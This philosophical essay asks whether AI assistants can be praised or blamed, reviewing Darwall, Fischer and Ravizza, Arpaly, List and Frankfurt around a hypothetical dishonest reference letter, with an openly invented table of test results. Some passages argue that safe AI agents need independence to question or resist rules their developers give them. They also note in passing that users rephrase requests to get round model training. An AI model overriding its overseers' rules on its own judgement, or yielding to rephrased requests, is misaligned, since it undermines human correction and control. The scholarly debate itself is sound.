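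Darwall's main example is a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The order itself gives the private a reason to do them only if the sergeant has the authority to give it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a Red Army sergeant would give a private in the White army no such reason by issuing the same order. The private might have another reason to do push-ups, for instance if the sergeant loved watching soldiers exercise, but that reason wouldn't depend on her authority.

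Whoever gives the order also assumes that the private can see that he should obey, which Darwall shows by comparing demands with advice. You can believe that I have a reason to take my medicine without assuming that I could ever see it. You can even advise me to take it and add "trust me", because the reason depends only on what is good for me. But when you tell a man to get off your foot and hold him responsible for doing it, you assume that he can see for himself that he should, or at least can once you point it out. Otherwise you would be holding him responsible for acting on a reason that he cannot appreciate.

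This is why making a demand differs from threatening someone. Suppose the sergeant sees signs of disobedience and reminds the private that she can put him in detention. A bully with no rank might threaten to lock him up for just as long. Fear could make the private drop to the floor in both cases, but the sergeant believes that he could accept her penalty as legitimate and that he has a reason to obey even if he could escape it. The bully has only made disobedience more unpleasant. Darwall borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's terms for this difference, saying that the sergeant obligates the private and the bully merely obliges him. Goading is cruder still, because an instructor who jabs a recruit with a stick until he moves gives him nothing to accept or reject.

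In Darwall's example, a sergeant gives orders to a private, who can't give orders to her. But she expects him to comply by accepting her authority and holding himself to the order, so Darwall argues that she must assume he has the authority to demand this of himself. He concludes that anyone who makes a demand of another person presupposes an authority that both share as free and rational agents, however unequal their ranks. He bases his account of morality on this shared authority, describing morality as a system of demands that equals can make of one another.

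Blame follows the same pattern. Darwall writes that its content is "You are to blame", which implies that you should be able to see this yourself. Someone who does see it feels guilt, and naturally expresses it by admitting the fault, apologising and making amends. Darwall cites Adam Smith's observation that resentment aims less to make an enemy suffer in turn than to make him realise that the person he injured did not deserve it. If the electrician couldn't understand that the tenant was entitled to tested wiring, her anger might frighten him into testing the next flat, but it couldn't make him see what he had owed her.

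### Second-personal competence

Second-personal competence is the capacity to recognise a legitimate demand and to comply because it is legitimate. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, says that this is ultimately what "free" should mean when philosophers call persons "free and rational". His discussion implies at least four abilities:

- The agent can consider a demand as a claim that someone may be entitled to make. Darwall thinks that merely considering it already grants the speaker a minimal authority to be heard.
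- It can take up the standpoint of one person among others and work out which demands it makes sense for people to make of each other from there.
- It can act on a demand because the demand is legitimate, and not only for the sake of a good outcome or to avoid a penalty.
- It can address demands to others and to itself, and so hold itself responsible when it falls short.

The second ability requires more than obedience. A private who would carry out any order from anybody, including an order to shoot a prisoner, fails to tell legitimate demands from illegitimate ones.

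The third is the hardest to see from outside, but Darwall's example of a middle-aged daughter whose parents keep pressing broccoli on her helps. She can get them to stop by persuading them that she will be better off choosing her own food, or by claiming that the choice is hers. Darwall thinks her parents would wrong her by overruling this claim even if they were right about the broccoli. Parents who cared only about her welfare would treat her protest as evidence of how much the nagging upset her. They would stop if that seemed best for her and start again as soon as the evidence changed.

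Darwall calls an agent a naive practical reasoner if all its reasons for acting come from the value of the states of affairs it could bring about. An AI system that reasons this way could pass all four tests for weighing a consideration such as danger, but a householder's objection would change its conduct only by changing its estimate of the consequences.

An agent that refuses to comply may still be competent. We can blame a private who understands a lawful order but ignores it, because he could have obeyed it for the right reason. Competence also seems to develop gradually. Darwall notes that parents sometimes treat a child as though she already had the standing to make and answer claims, because this can help her acquire it. Psychopaths are a harder case because they may understand demands without caring about them, and the dispute over whether accountability requires moral feeling depends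 partly on whether they are accountable.

Competence also affects which reasons apply to someone. Darwall holds that a second-personal reason applies to a person only if we can reasonably expect him to accept it and the authority behind it. If an assistant lacks this competence, the danger to householders still counts against writing the dishonest reference. But the assistant has no further reason based on anyone's authority to demand honesty, and it is not accountable to anyone for writing the letter.

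### Blame and disesteem

Darwall separates holding people to account from appraising their character. In *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), he writes that disesteem, contempt and disgust "lack an intrinsically addressing, second-personal element", even when they are moral attitudes. Blame has that element because it implicitly addresses a demand to the person blamed. Appraisal respect is a form of esteem, so it makes no demand on its object either. We can admire or despise a Roman senator without calling on him to do anything. We can fairly call such appraisal third-personal if we mean only that it lacks the element of address.

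Darwall warns that "second person" doesn't mean "second party". If an electrician injures a tenant, a neighbour who is indignant on her behalf is a third party, but his indignation is second-personal because it holds the electrician to a demand. If the tenant eventually gives up on the electrician and simply despises him, her contempt isn't second-personal, even though she is the one he injured.

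Their involvement affects what each of them can demand. The tenant has her own authority to claim compensation, insist on an apology or forgive the electrician. The neighbour can't forgive him on her behalf. But the neighbour and everyone else, including the electrician himself, share what Darwall calls representative authority, the standing they have as members of the moral community to hold people responsible.

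R. Jay Wallace doubts that the authority behind blame works as Darwall's account requires. Blaming the electrician doesn't create a duty to test the wiring in the way that the sergeant's order creates a reason. Wallace suggests that second-personal reasons make sense only where one person owes something to another in particular, as with a promise. Darwall replies that we can't explain what it is to owe something to someone without the idea of authority to hold people to account. He adds that this idea also covers duties owed to nobody in particular, such as a possible duty not to destroy beautiful things wantonly.

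The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related doubt about whether "the moral community" can demand anything. Three strangers caught in the same snowstorm can truly say "we are in a snowstorm", but they don't form a group that acts. Two people playing patty-cake do form such a group, because each is playing only if both take themselves to be playing together. Darwall needs a community more like the players than the strangers, and it is not obvious that all free and rational agents form one.

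Even so, the contrast between blame and disesteem is useful. Darwall quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that we admire people for doing some things, and perhaps despise them for not doing them, while admitting that they were not bound to do them. The term "second-personal appraisal" joins two ideas with different thresholds. An agent can earn esteem or disesteem for its character only if it acts for reasons that show what it values, and it can be accountable only if it is also able to take up a demand. An assistant that met only the lower threshold could deserve to be called callous for writing the electrician's letter, but an injured householder would have no complaint against the assistant itself.

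Talking to an assistant can hide this distinction. A user who types "you lied to me" is using the grammatical second person, but whether the demand in that sentence reaches anyone depends on whether the assistant is competent to take it up.

### Korsgaard's second person within

Korsgaard regards the idea of a second-personal reason as an advance because it explains the difference between having a duty about something and owing something to someone. A museum curator has a duty to look after a painting, but she doesn't owe it to the painting to do so. Korsgaard disagrees with Darwall about how we discover the capacity to bind ourselves.

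Kant held that a free will gives laws to itself, which he called autonomy, and that the moral law is the law of such a will. Many Kantians try to show that anyone who deliberates about what to do is already committed to this. Darwall disagrees. He points to the naive practical reasoner, who deliberates intelligibly about how to bring about good states of affairs without supposing that his own will is a source of reasons. On Darwall's view, we learn that we have autonomy only when we make and respond to demands.

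Korsgaard replies that self-conscious agents stand in a second-personal relation to themselves from the start. Suppose a clerk notices that she is inclined to write the misleading letter because the electrician is a friend. She can ask herself whether his friendship is a good enough reason. If she decides it isn't, she has made a rule for herself, and she answers to herself if she breaks it. She can discover this capacity without anyone else making a demand of her. Korsgaard adds that Darwall's own argument relies on the same capacity. He twice quotes Kant's remark that I can recognise an obligation to others only insofar as I put myself under obligation.

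She concedes that this account is incomplete. My authority over myself can explain why I owe it to myself to treat you decently, but not why I owe it to you. We need Darwall's second-personal reasons to explain that.

Her most damaging argument uses the naive reasoner against Darwall. A commander and a soldier might both think it is a fact about the world that rank makes it right for inferiors to obey. The soldier freely follows the commander's orders because he accepts this principle, and he accepts blame when he fails. Darwall allows that an agent can make such a principle his own without having autonomy in Kant's sense, so it is hard to see why the commander must presuppose that the soldier has an authority equal to his own. Darwall would say that the soldier exercises that authority whenever he holds himself responsible. But the soldier's ability to hold himself to an order does not by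 itself show that the two are entitled to make claims on each other as equals, and this inference seems to be the weakest step in the book's argument.

Korsgaard and Darwall agree that an accountable agent must be able to bind itself, but they disagree about where that ability shows up. On Korsgaard's view, an AI assistant that could question its own inclination and act on the answer would already have the core of accountability, even if no one had ever made a demand of it. On Darwall's view, we might learn very little from the assistant's private deliberation, and would have to see how it dealt with other people's claims.

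### Is the standpoint optional?

Someone might accept everything Darwall says about what making demands presupposes and still decide not to make any. Korsgaard reports that Darwall takes this worry seriously. He points out that resentment is hard to avoid, and that even Stalin was prone to it, but he admits that this psychological difficulty doesn't settle whether we should see one another as accountable to one another.

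His philosophical answer, near the end of the book, is that someone who never took up the second-person standpoint would fail to appreciate reasons that those who have taken it up can validate "from a more comprehensive view that includes it". He also argues that second-personal reasons fit the leading accounts of what a reason for action is, so they are no more suspect than reasons based on good outcomes.

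The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that an agent without second-personal reasons could be a different form of rational agent rather than one that is missing something. An oak doesn't move about or feel, but it is not a defective animal. He also thinks Darwall's answer fits badly with Darwall's own use of the naive practical reasoner, who was supposed to be a coherent kind of agent. Lerm (2012), in *Second-personal reasons*, argues more radically that morality needs something like these reasons but that no such reasons exist.

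The comparison with the oak seems fair, at least for agents that can't enter the standpoint at all. We can criticize a person who understands that others have claims on him and dismisses them. But we would have no grounds to blame a system for ignoring claims it can't understand, even if it reasons brilliantly about outcomes. We might still have very good reasons not to put it in charge of anything.

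### Strawson's pessimist

Darwall presents Strawson as an ally in arguing that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible. He calls this thesis "Strawson's Point" and quotes *Freedom and Resentment*, where Strawson writes that social usefulness is not "the right sort" of basis for blame and punishment as we understand them.

Miller reread the passage and found that Strawson was imagining what a pessimist about free will would say to an optimist who defends blame by its useful effects, rather than giving his own view. Strawson agrees with the pessimist that the optimist has left out the attitudes that blame and punishment express. But at the end of the lecture he calls the optimist's position the right one, if radically modified, and says that it is "far from wrong" to stress the good effects of these practices.

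Miller thinks Darwall missed this because he neglected Strawson's objective stance, from which good consequences may look like the right reason for a practice. Strawson later denied, in *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), that only one of the two stances, objective or participant, shows us how things really are.

Miller's reading of Strawson is convincing, but as he acknowledges, it does limited damage to Darwall's position, because Darwall's arguments don't depend on who first made them. We can't make ourselves feel guilty by reflecting on how useful guilt would be, just as we can't make ourselves believe it is raining because the belief would be convenient. Miller also grants that we can't conclude who deserves blame from a theory that covers only which actions have the best consequences.

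### Presupposing a capacity and having it

Darwall's argument shows what we must suppose about someone we hold to account, but that supposition could still be false. For example, people who swear at a printer as if it ought to have known better are wrong about the printer. Darwall acknowledges in a footnote that any assumption of authority might be mistaken, and the same is true of the assumption that whoever we are addressing can respond to that authority.

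For human beings, Darwall supplements his argument from presuppositions with empirical evidence. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a chapter in which he draws on experimental psychology to argue that second-personal capacities influence people's conduct nearly everywhere. The reviewer complains that this shows only that we have such capacities, not how they are possible. But it is the right sort of evidence for deciding whether a particular kind of agent has them. In *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) propose developing his analysis of moral concepts into an account of human moral psychology, which would make competence an empirical question.

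Korsgaard asks how we can presuppose autonomy in other people if our only access to it is through the demands we make of them. A sergeant could check her assumption about the private by watching how he handles demands more generally. She could find out whether he does his push-ups when nobody can catch him skipping them, which he probably would not do if he obeyed only from fear. She could also see whether he refuses an order she has no right to give, which he would not do if he obeyed everybody, and whether he protests when she breaks a rule that binds her too. Similar checks on a language model would be harder to interpret, because it may reproduce the protests and apologies in its training text without the capacity they normally express.

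We can also make the opposite mistake and withhold demands from someone who could take them up. Masters have given slaves orders while denying that the slaves had any standing to make claims in return. The slaves had the capacity to take up demands regardless of what their masters presupposed. As Darwall writes in a passage Korsgaard quotes, "not even universal disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons".

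## The view that responsiveness to reasons is enough

Many philosophers think that being able to track reasons and act on them is enough to make an agent open to moral appraisal, even if it lacks the second-personal competence that Darwall requires for accountability. Most versions of this view don't require consciousness (Semler also thinks that moral agency is possible without it), so this family of views is the most favorable to the idea that an AI system could deserve praise or blame. The versions differ on how much an agent must be able to track.

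### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the lowest threshold. They wanted a "mind-less morality" that would let people discuss the conduct of software without first settling whether it has mental states. They call a system an agent if it can change its state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

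The electrical firm's email filter meets all three conditions. It sorts each message as it arrives, and it rebuilds its index every night unprompted. When staff rescue a message from the junk folder, it changes its sorting rules.

Floridi and Sanders apply these conditions relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. An office manager who sees only messages and folders will find that the filter's rules change. The filter's programmer sees one fixed procedure updating stored numbers, so at her level the filter isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent.

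They define moral goodness by a threshold on what the observer can measure. Let $m(a)$ be the harm done by an action $a$, and $T$ the most harm we will tolerate. An agent is morally good if $m(a) \le T$ for every action it performs, and evil if $m(a) > T$ for any of them. If the firm tolerates no lost safety reports, and the filter sends a tenant's message about a burning smell from a socket to junk, then the filter is evil by this definition.

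Most people would find this absurd, and the usual objection is that the account counts too many things as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders accept that it greatly enlarges the class, in which they also include animals and organisations. They also separate moral agency from responsibility, so they don't conclude that anyone should blame the filter. But then calling the filter "evil" adds little to calling it "dangerous" or "defective". The definition is also too harsh, since a person who crossed the threshold once in fifty years would be evil by the same rule. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critique of their work, finds difficulties with all three conditions and points out that their moral agents are essentially systems viewed at a particular level of abstraction.

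We can keep what is useful in this approach without calling any machine good or evil. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes ten criteria for language models in morally sensitive jobs, such as running a driverless bus, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction. He asks whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do, and assumes that the system is not itself a moral agent. That is a sensible way to decide whether to deploy such a bus. But his criteria include responding to morally relevant factors, and many philosophers think that an agent that really does this, rather than just appearing to, can be morally appraised, so they would want an argument for his assumption.

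### Agency in degrees

Many systems fall somewhere between the email filter and a person. Dung represents a system's agency as a point in a space with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, requires only that crediting the system with goals helps us predict or understand it. Bacteria have it, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.
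- Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intervention. A system has more of it if it learns how to behave than if its designer specifies this.
- Efficacy is the power to affect the world without someone else carrying out the change.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of a later one.
- Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons.

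Dung doesn't think we can always say which of two systems has more agency overall. An overall score would be misleading for moral appraisal anyway. He notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other dimensions of agency. Such a person can still be generous or spiteful, and her family can admire or resent her for it. A bacterium has a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but nobody has grounds to resent it.

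Chai and Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree, and they list seven basic capacities. These include some mentioned earlier, such as planning and learning from feedback, as well as assigning expected values to options and choosing among them. Even a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to anchor, has several of these capacities to a low degree. Chai and Railton then list what more sophisticated agents can do, such as model other minds, reflect on themselves and regulate their conduct by norms.

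The capacities that matter most to moral appraisal are on this further list. A missile that picked its own route and learned from its near misses could score well on all seven basic capacities yet be unable to give any weight to the people underneath it. So we can't infer how much praise or blame a system is open to from how much agency it has. We need a threshold for the capacity to respond to reasons, including moral ones, instead.

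### Fischer and Ravizza's test

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed the best-known threshold in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in response to a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt had made famous. A man does something wrong for his own reasons. A hidden device would make him do it if he wavered, but he never does, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have avoided doing wrong, but he still seems blameworthy.

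Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action, which they called its mechanism. The man's own thinking produced his action, and the device played no part. We should therefore hold this process fixed, imagine that his reasons had been different, and ask what it would have led him to do.

To blame someone for an act, we can't require that they would always have done what they had sufficient reason to do, because then nobody would be to blame for weakness of will. But it isn't enough that they would have acted differently in some imaginable situation. A clerk who would refuse to write a dishonest reference only if the request came on green paper responds to something, but we would doubt her sanity.

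Their solution, moderate reasons-responsiveness, asks more of an agent's recognition of reasons than of its reaction to them. The mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means that it recognises sufficient reasons in a pattern that makes sense and fits the facts. For example, if a clerk sees that a £100 bribe isn't worth a stranger's safety, she should see the same about £50. Some of the reasons she recognises must be moral, a condition meant to exclude small children and animals. But the mechanism need only be weakly reactive. There must be at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to act differently, and acts differently for that reason. (Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends on its history.)

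To apply this test to a person, we have to imagine what she would have done if one fact had been different, because we can't rerun the situation. An experimenter can come close to rerunning it with a language model. Suppose she gives our assistant ten variants of the electrician's reference, each with a changed fact that gives the assistant sufficient reason to write the letter instead of declining. She runs each variant 100 times and counts how often the assistant identifies the changed fact as a sufficient reason to write, and how often it writes. All the numbers below are invented.

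| What changes | Recognises the reason | Writes the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants a frank letter that reports the shock | 98 | 97 |
| An inquiry has found that someone else certified the flat | 95 | 93 |
| He has retrained, and the letter will report both the shock and the retraining | 97 | 95 |
| The tenant needs written confirmation of the shock for her compensation claim | 96 | 96 |
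| The owner wants to leave out only that he is often late | 90 | 82 |
| The new employer has the incident report and asks only about his manner with customers | 92 | 88 |
| The letter is a spoof for his leaving party | 91 | 74 |
| The letter is a specimen for a course on spotting dishonest references | 88 | 57 |
| The letter is filler for testing a template, and the owner will delete it | 84 | 69 |
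| His brother is threatening the owner, who will hand over the letter and then warn the employer | 71 | 6 |

This assistant recognises the reason in 902 of 1,000 runs and writes the letter in 757. Several of the reasons are moral ones, such as the tenant's need for evidence, and the pattern makes sense. If we take what the assistant writes about its reasons at face value, it meets this view's standard. The last row doesn't count against that, even though the assistant usually sees that the owner is in danger and almost always refuses to help her. We might call a person who behaved this way rigid or timid, and both are criticisms of someone who could have done better.

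Suppose another assistant recognises the reason in all ten variants, but writes only the frank letter. It would pass too, because Fischer and Ravizza held that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason for acting differently can react to any. Alfred Mele replied with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire, but can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door. The fact that he would flee a fire doesn't seem to show that he is to blame for missing the wedding.

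Mele's objection is even stronger for language models. With people, we have some reason to think that a single will is at work in both situations. Training could leave a model flexible about frank letters but completely fixed about threats, so its success with frank letters would tell us very little about how it handles threats. It would be safer to require that models react to reasons across a reasonable range of cases.

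Another difficulty is that Fischer and Ravizza gave no general account of when two actions come from the same mechanism. The assistant might write the spoof because it understands that nobody will rely on the spoof, or because the words "leaving party" make a cheerful reply more likely.

In a similar test, reported in *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas and then changed the circumstances, for instance by adding a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero so that the same prompt would keep producing the same output. The models adjusted their choices, and Porter concludes that they have features of moral agency and a functional kind of free will.

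This is weak evidence that the models responded to reasons, because a model that gives way to pressure can change its decisions in the same way. Porter says that the hypothesis would fail if the models' decisions stayed the same when the context shifted. But social pressure is often no reason to change one's mind. Under this test, our assistant's holding firm while the owner pleaded would count against the hypothesis, even though it was the right response.

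### Huckleberry Finn

Fischer and Ravizza's test identifies which agents are open to appraisal, but not how much praise an agent has earned on a particular occasion. Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, doesn't meet this condition. Arpaly adds that he still wouldn't meet it if an invisible hand made honesty profitable every time. His fair prices would still be a kind of accident, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident.

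Kantians often say that the grocer lacks the motive of doing what is right because it is right. Arpaly thinks this motive is neither sufficient nor necessary for praise. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who very much wants to kill a woman named Tamara. He believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is, and he leaves her alone because she is Jewish. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but her ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong, so he deserves no praise.

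She uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that the motive isn't necessary. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, can't find an excuse for helping Jim, and resolves to turn him in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he decides that he is weak and may as well be a bad boy.

Huck would deserve no credit if only a reflex, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, had stopped him from handing Jim over. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett read him in roughly this way, as merely soft-hearted. Arpaly thinks the novel supports a better reading. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks, worries and hopes much as he does, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. He has come to see Jim as a person without ever forming the belief that he should help him.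 On this reading, Huck acts as he does because Jim is a person, which is an excellent reason not to hand him over. Arpaly therefore thinks Huck deserves praise, even though his deliberation favoured handing Jim over.

An agent can deserve moral praise for an action even if it didn't deliberate about it, or deliberated and reached the wrong conclusion. Deliberating also isn't enough to make a system open to moral appraisal, because the system could deliberate expertly about profit without being able to give weight to any moral consideration.

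This makes it risky to appraise an assistant by what it writes before it acts. Suppose a firm trains an assistant to treat clients' instructions as binding. When asked for the electrician's reference, it writes in its chain of thought that it ought to hide the shock, but then produces a letter that mentions it. An engineer would probably report a bug, but the assistant might be a little like Huck. To find out, we would have to know whether it mentioned the shock because of the danger to householders, and whether that danger makes a similar difference in other cases.

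Huck can deliberate, though badly, so his case doesn't show that the capacity to deliberate is unnecessary. The case is compatible with Dung's suggestion that an agent must be able to reflect on its reasons. Arpaly herself thinks that people who deliberate badly are at a disadvantage, because some good actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard without deliberating well.

She also holds that, other things being equal, people deserve more praise the more deeply they care about what makes their action right. She compares three people who give to charity. One would give even in a severe depression, another gives as long as nothing serious is troubling her, and the third gives on a whim because a charity rang and her credit card was near the bed. They may all give for the same reason, but the depth of their concern differs. Arpaly similarly contrasts Huck with Joseph Goebbels,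 who sometimes felt compassion for the Nazis' victims and easily overcame it. If he had once been too tired to overcome it and had let an acquaintance leave Germany, he would have deserved very little credit.

Consistent behavior doesn't always show concern. Arpaly describes a teacher called Steve who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. This speaks well of him if it shows devotion to his students, but not if he would have turned up just as faithfully to supervise children in an unsafe fireworks factory. An assistant's long record of refusing to lie needs the same scrutiny.

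Arpaly suggests three rough signs of deep concern: what people feel, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them. Experimenters can look for the last two in an assistant. They can leave the danger to strangers unmentioned and see whether the assistant brings it up, or have the owner ask five times and see whether it still declines. The first sign is more of a problem because Arpaly treats concern as a form of desire without saying what desires are. If having a desire requires feeling something, an assistant could show both of the other signs and still have no concern.

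Blame works in a similar way on her account. Acting from ill will is worst, other things being equal, as when someone is rude because she enjoys hurting people. But not caring enough is also blameworthy, as when someone who wants to vent after a long day says hurtful things without minding the effect. So if an assistant wrote the electrician's letter, we could blame it without finding malice, as long as it could have responded to the danger and was indifferent to it.

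### From firms to free machines

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to organisations, which people already treat as agents. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) quotes his conditions for being an intentional agent in a minimal sense. The entity must have states that represent how things are and states that encode its goals, and it must be able to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions, and its judgements can differ from those of most of its members.

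Suppose three partners run the electrical firm. They will refuse the electrician a reference only if the shock was his fault and his new job carries the same risk.

| | His fault? | Same risk? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner B | Yes | No | No |
| Partner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the partners vote on the two questions and the firm draws the conclusion, the firm refuses, although two of the three partners think it shouldn't. List and Philip Pettit use cases with this structure in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that we can't always reduce a group's attitudes to its members' attitudes on the same matter. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about what would be right, and has control over what it does. None of these conditions requires a brain, so an AI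 system might meet them too.

Chai and Railton draw the same comparison with companies, which courts fine and break up without supposing that they have a unified psyche or moral emotions. In their view, it is enough that a company can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and respond to benefits and harms. They add that penalties such as restricted access to resources could teach an AI agent to behave better.

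But the comparison with firms is limited, because a firm recognises moral reasons only through the people in it. If none of the partners could see why a stranger's safety matters, no voting rule would enable the firm to see it. A neural network has no members, so we have to show that the network itself can recognise moral reasons. Better conduct in response to penalties wouldn't show this, since penalties could also improve the conduct of a system that had no understanding of why its conduct was wrong.

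Altehenger and Menges also point out that toddlers and many animals meet List's conditions for minimal agency, although it seems an open question whether they can be blameworthy. List proposes that assets or insurance should back AI systems so that injured people can receive compensation. This could help an injured householder a great deal, but it wouldn't show that the assistant deserved blame.

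List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, addresses a different worry, that a computer can't deserve praise or blame because it can't help what it does. He thinks that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternative possibilities and has control over the resulting actions. He proposes to test this by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system in this way, rather than by looking for a mysterious property or indeterministic algorithms. In the first version of the paper, he used a stricter test, which was whether viewing the system in this way was "explanatorily indispensable".

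His argument depends on distinguishing levels of description. He told the science writer Horgan, in *Free Will Is Real*, that we can think of people as heaps of interacting particles or as intentional agents, and that there is no support for a deterministic picture of psychology. Suppose a clerk is wondering whether to write the letter, and two physical states of her brain, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both amount to that psychological state. The laws of physics might lead from $s_1$ to her refusing and from $s_2$ to her writing it. Then a complete description of her psychology leaves both actions open, even though her physical state determines which one she takes.

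An assistant might similarly be able to act in more than one way, since two wordings of a request could lead it to different actions while leaving its goals and information the same. But even a tossed coin has alternatives of this kind, because it can land either way at the level at which we describe coins. What matters is whether the assistant's goals and its understanding of the situation control which action it takes.

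Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a 2025 study in which the philosopher Frank Martela argued that current systems meet all three conditions for free will. He considered two agents built on language models: Voyager, which explores and makes things in the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day drones. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, his criterion is whether an outside observer must assume that something makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour.

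Martela's case for this functional kind of free will is plausible. Voyager's goal of making a tool explains why it went looking for iron better than a list of billions of network weights would. But the drone example shows that functional free will is far from enough for moral appraisal. A drone could have goals, options and control over its fire without being able to recognise that a bystander's life counts against shooting. Functional free will might answer the complaint that a machine has no choice, but the machine would still have to pass a test like Fischer and Ravizza's for responsiveness to moral reasons.

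*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which it says requires consciousness and emotions. We can leave open whether revising goals requires consciousness and still ask whether an agent must be able to revise its goals to be praiseworthy.

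### Must a praiseworthy agent be able to do wrong?

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) argues that an agent can deserve moral praise only if it can also decide against moral reasons. He imagines a maintenance robot called MU14 at a military facility. A slightly drunk colleague, Frank, is blocking a doorway and won't move. The robot believes that using its taser on Frank would clear the way, but that doing so would be morally wrong. It also believes, at a higher level, that it should accept this judgement as a guide to action.

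Podschwadek thinks that the robot deserves praise only because of the last belief, which he calls normative endorsement. If it spared Frank because it feared being dismantled, it would be in the same position as the grocer. If its makers had hard-wired it to obey moral rules whatever happened, it would be good only in the way a sharp knife is. But a robot that can endorse moral rules can also reject them. It might notice that the rules it has learned conflict, or that they give no guidance in some situations, and stop treating them as binding. Manufacturers could perhaps prevent this by keeping the robot from examining the rules, but then the robot would no longer be praiseworthy.

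Podschwadek's standard conflicts with Arpaly's account. Huck endorses the judgement that he should not help Jim, so by that standard he earns no praise. I think that Arpaly is right about Huck, and that endorsement is therefore too strong a requirement.

Praise may not require the ability to choose wrongly, either. Susan Wolf argued in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) that a person can deserve praise for a good act even if her character made it impossible for her to do anything else. When we say that a kind woman couldn't hurt a fly, we still give her credit, because she can't do it as a result of seeing so clearly what is wrong with it.

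Still, Podschwadek's hard-wired robot is clearly missing something. Suppose Frank is blocking the only way into a burning room with people inside, and only the taser will move him. A robot with an unbreakable rule against using its taser on colleagues would stand and wait, failing to respond to a very strong moral reason. That failure explains why it deserves no praise for sparing Frank on an ordinary day, without our having to add that it lacks the option of being cruel.

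So a weaker version of Podschwadek's claim survives. An agent that deserves praise must be able to question the rules it has been given, which means it may sometimes reach the wrong answer. How often it does depends on how well it reasons, and a very good reasoner might almost never go wrong.

Developers haven't hard-wired current language models in the way Podschwadek describes. Training makes some answers much less likely, and users often find wordings that produce them anyway. But to decide against a moral reason, a model would have to consider an objection to its rule about honesty on its merits. A model that writes the electrician's letter because the owner has rephrased her request hasn't done that.

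Podschwadek expects that governments might insist on robots that can't question their moral rules, because these would be safer. Chai and Railton give a reason to doubt that they would be safer. At the age of three or four, children in many cultures start to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair, and Chai and Railton think safe AI agents will need some of the same independence. An assistant that could never question a rule would also follow a bad one. If its developer had trained it to put clients first, it would write the electrician's letter every time.

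## The view that an agent must govern itself

Many philosophers think an agent can be morally appraised only if it governs itself, meaning that it can endorse its motives or refuse to act on them. An assistant whose developer trained it to put clients first could still respond to many reasons. It might correct an invoice that overcharged a tenant, and it might write a reference for an electrician despite seeing exactly how the reference could get somebody hurt. On this view, the assistant does not govern itself, because it never asks whether putting clients first is a good way to act.

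### Frankfurt's wanton

Many animals want things, and some seem to deliberate about how to get them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that people differ from other animals in also having desires about their desires. A man who keeps drifting away from his desk may want his desire to concentrate to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, which requires more than wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

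Frankfurt called an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton could have "rational faculties of a high order" and deliberate about how to get what he wants. But he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him.

Frankfurt imagined three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it, but always gives in. The wanton addict may also feel some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. He can't help taking the drug, but Frankfurt thought he may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

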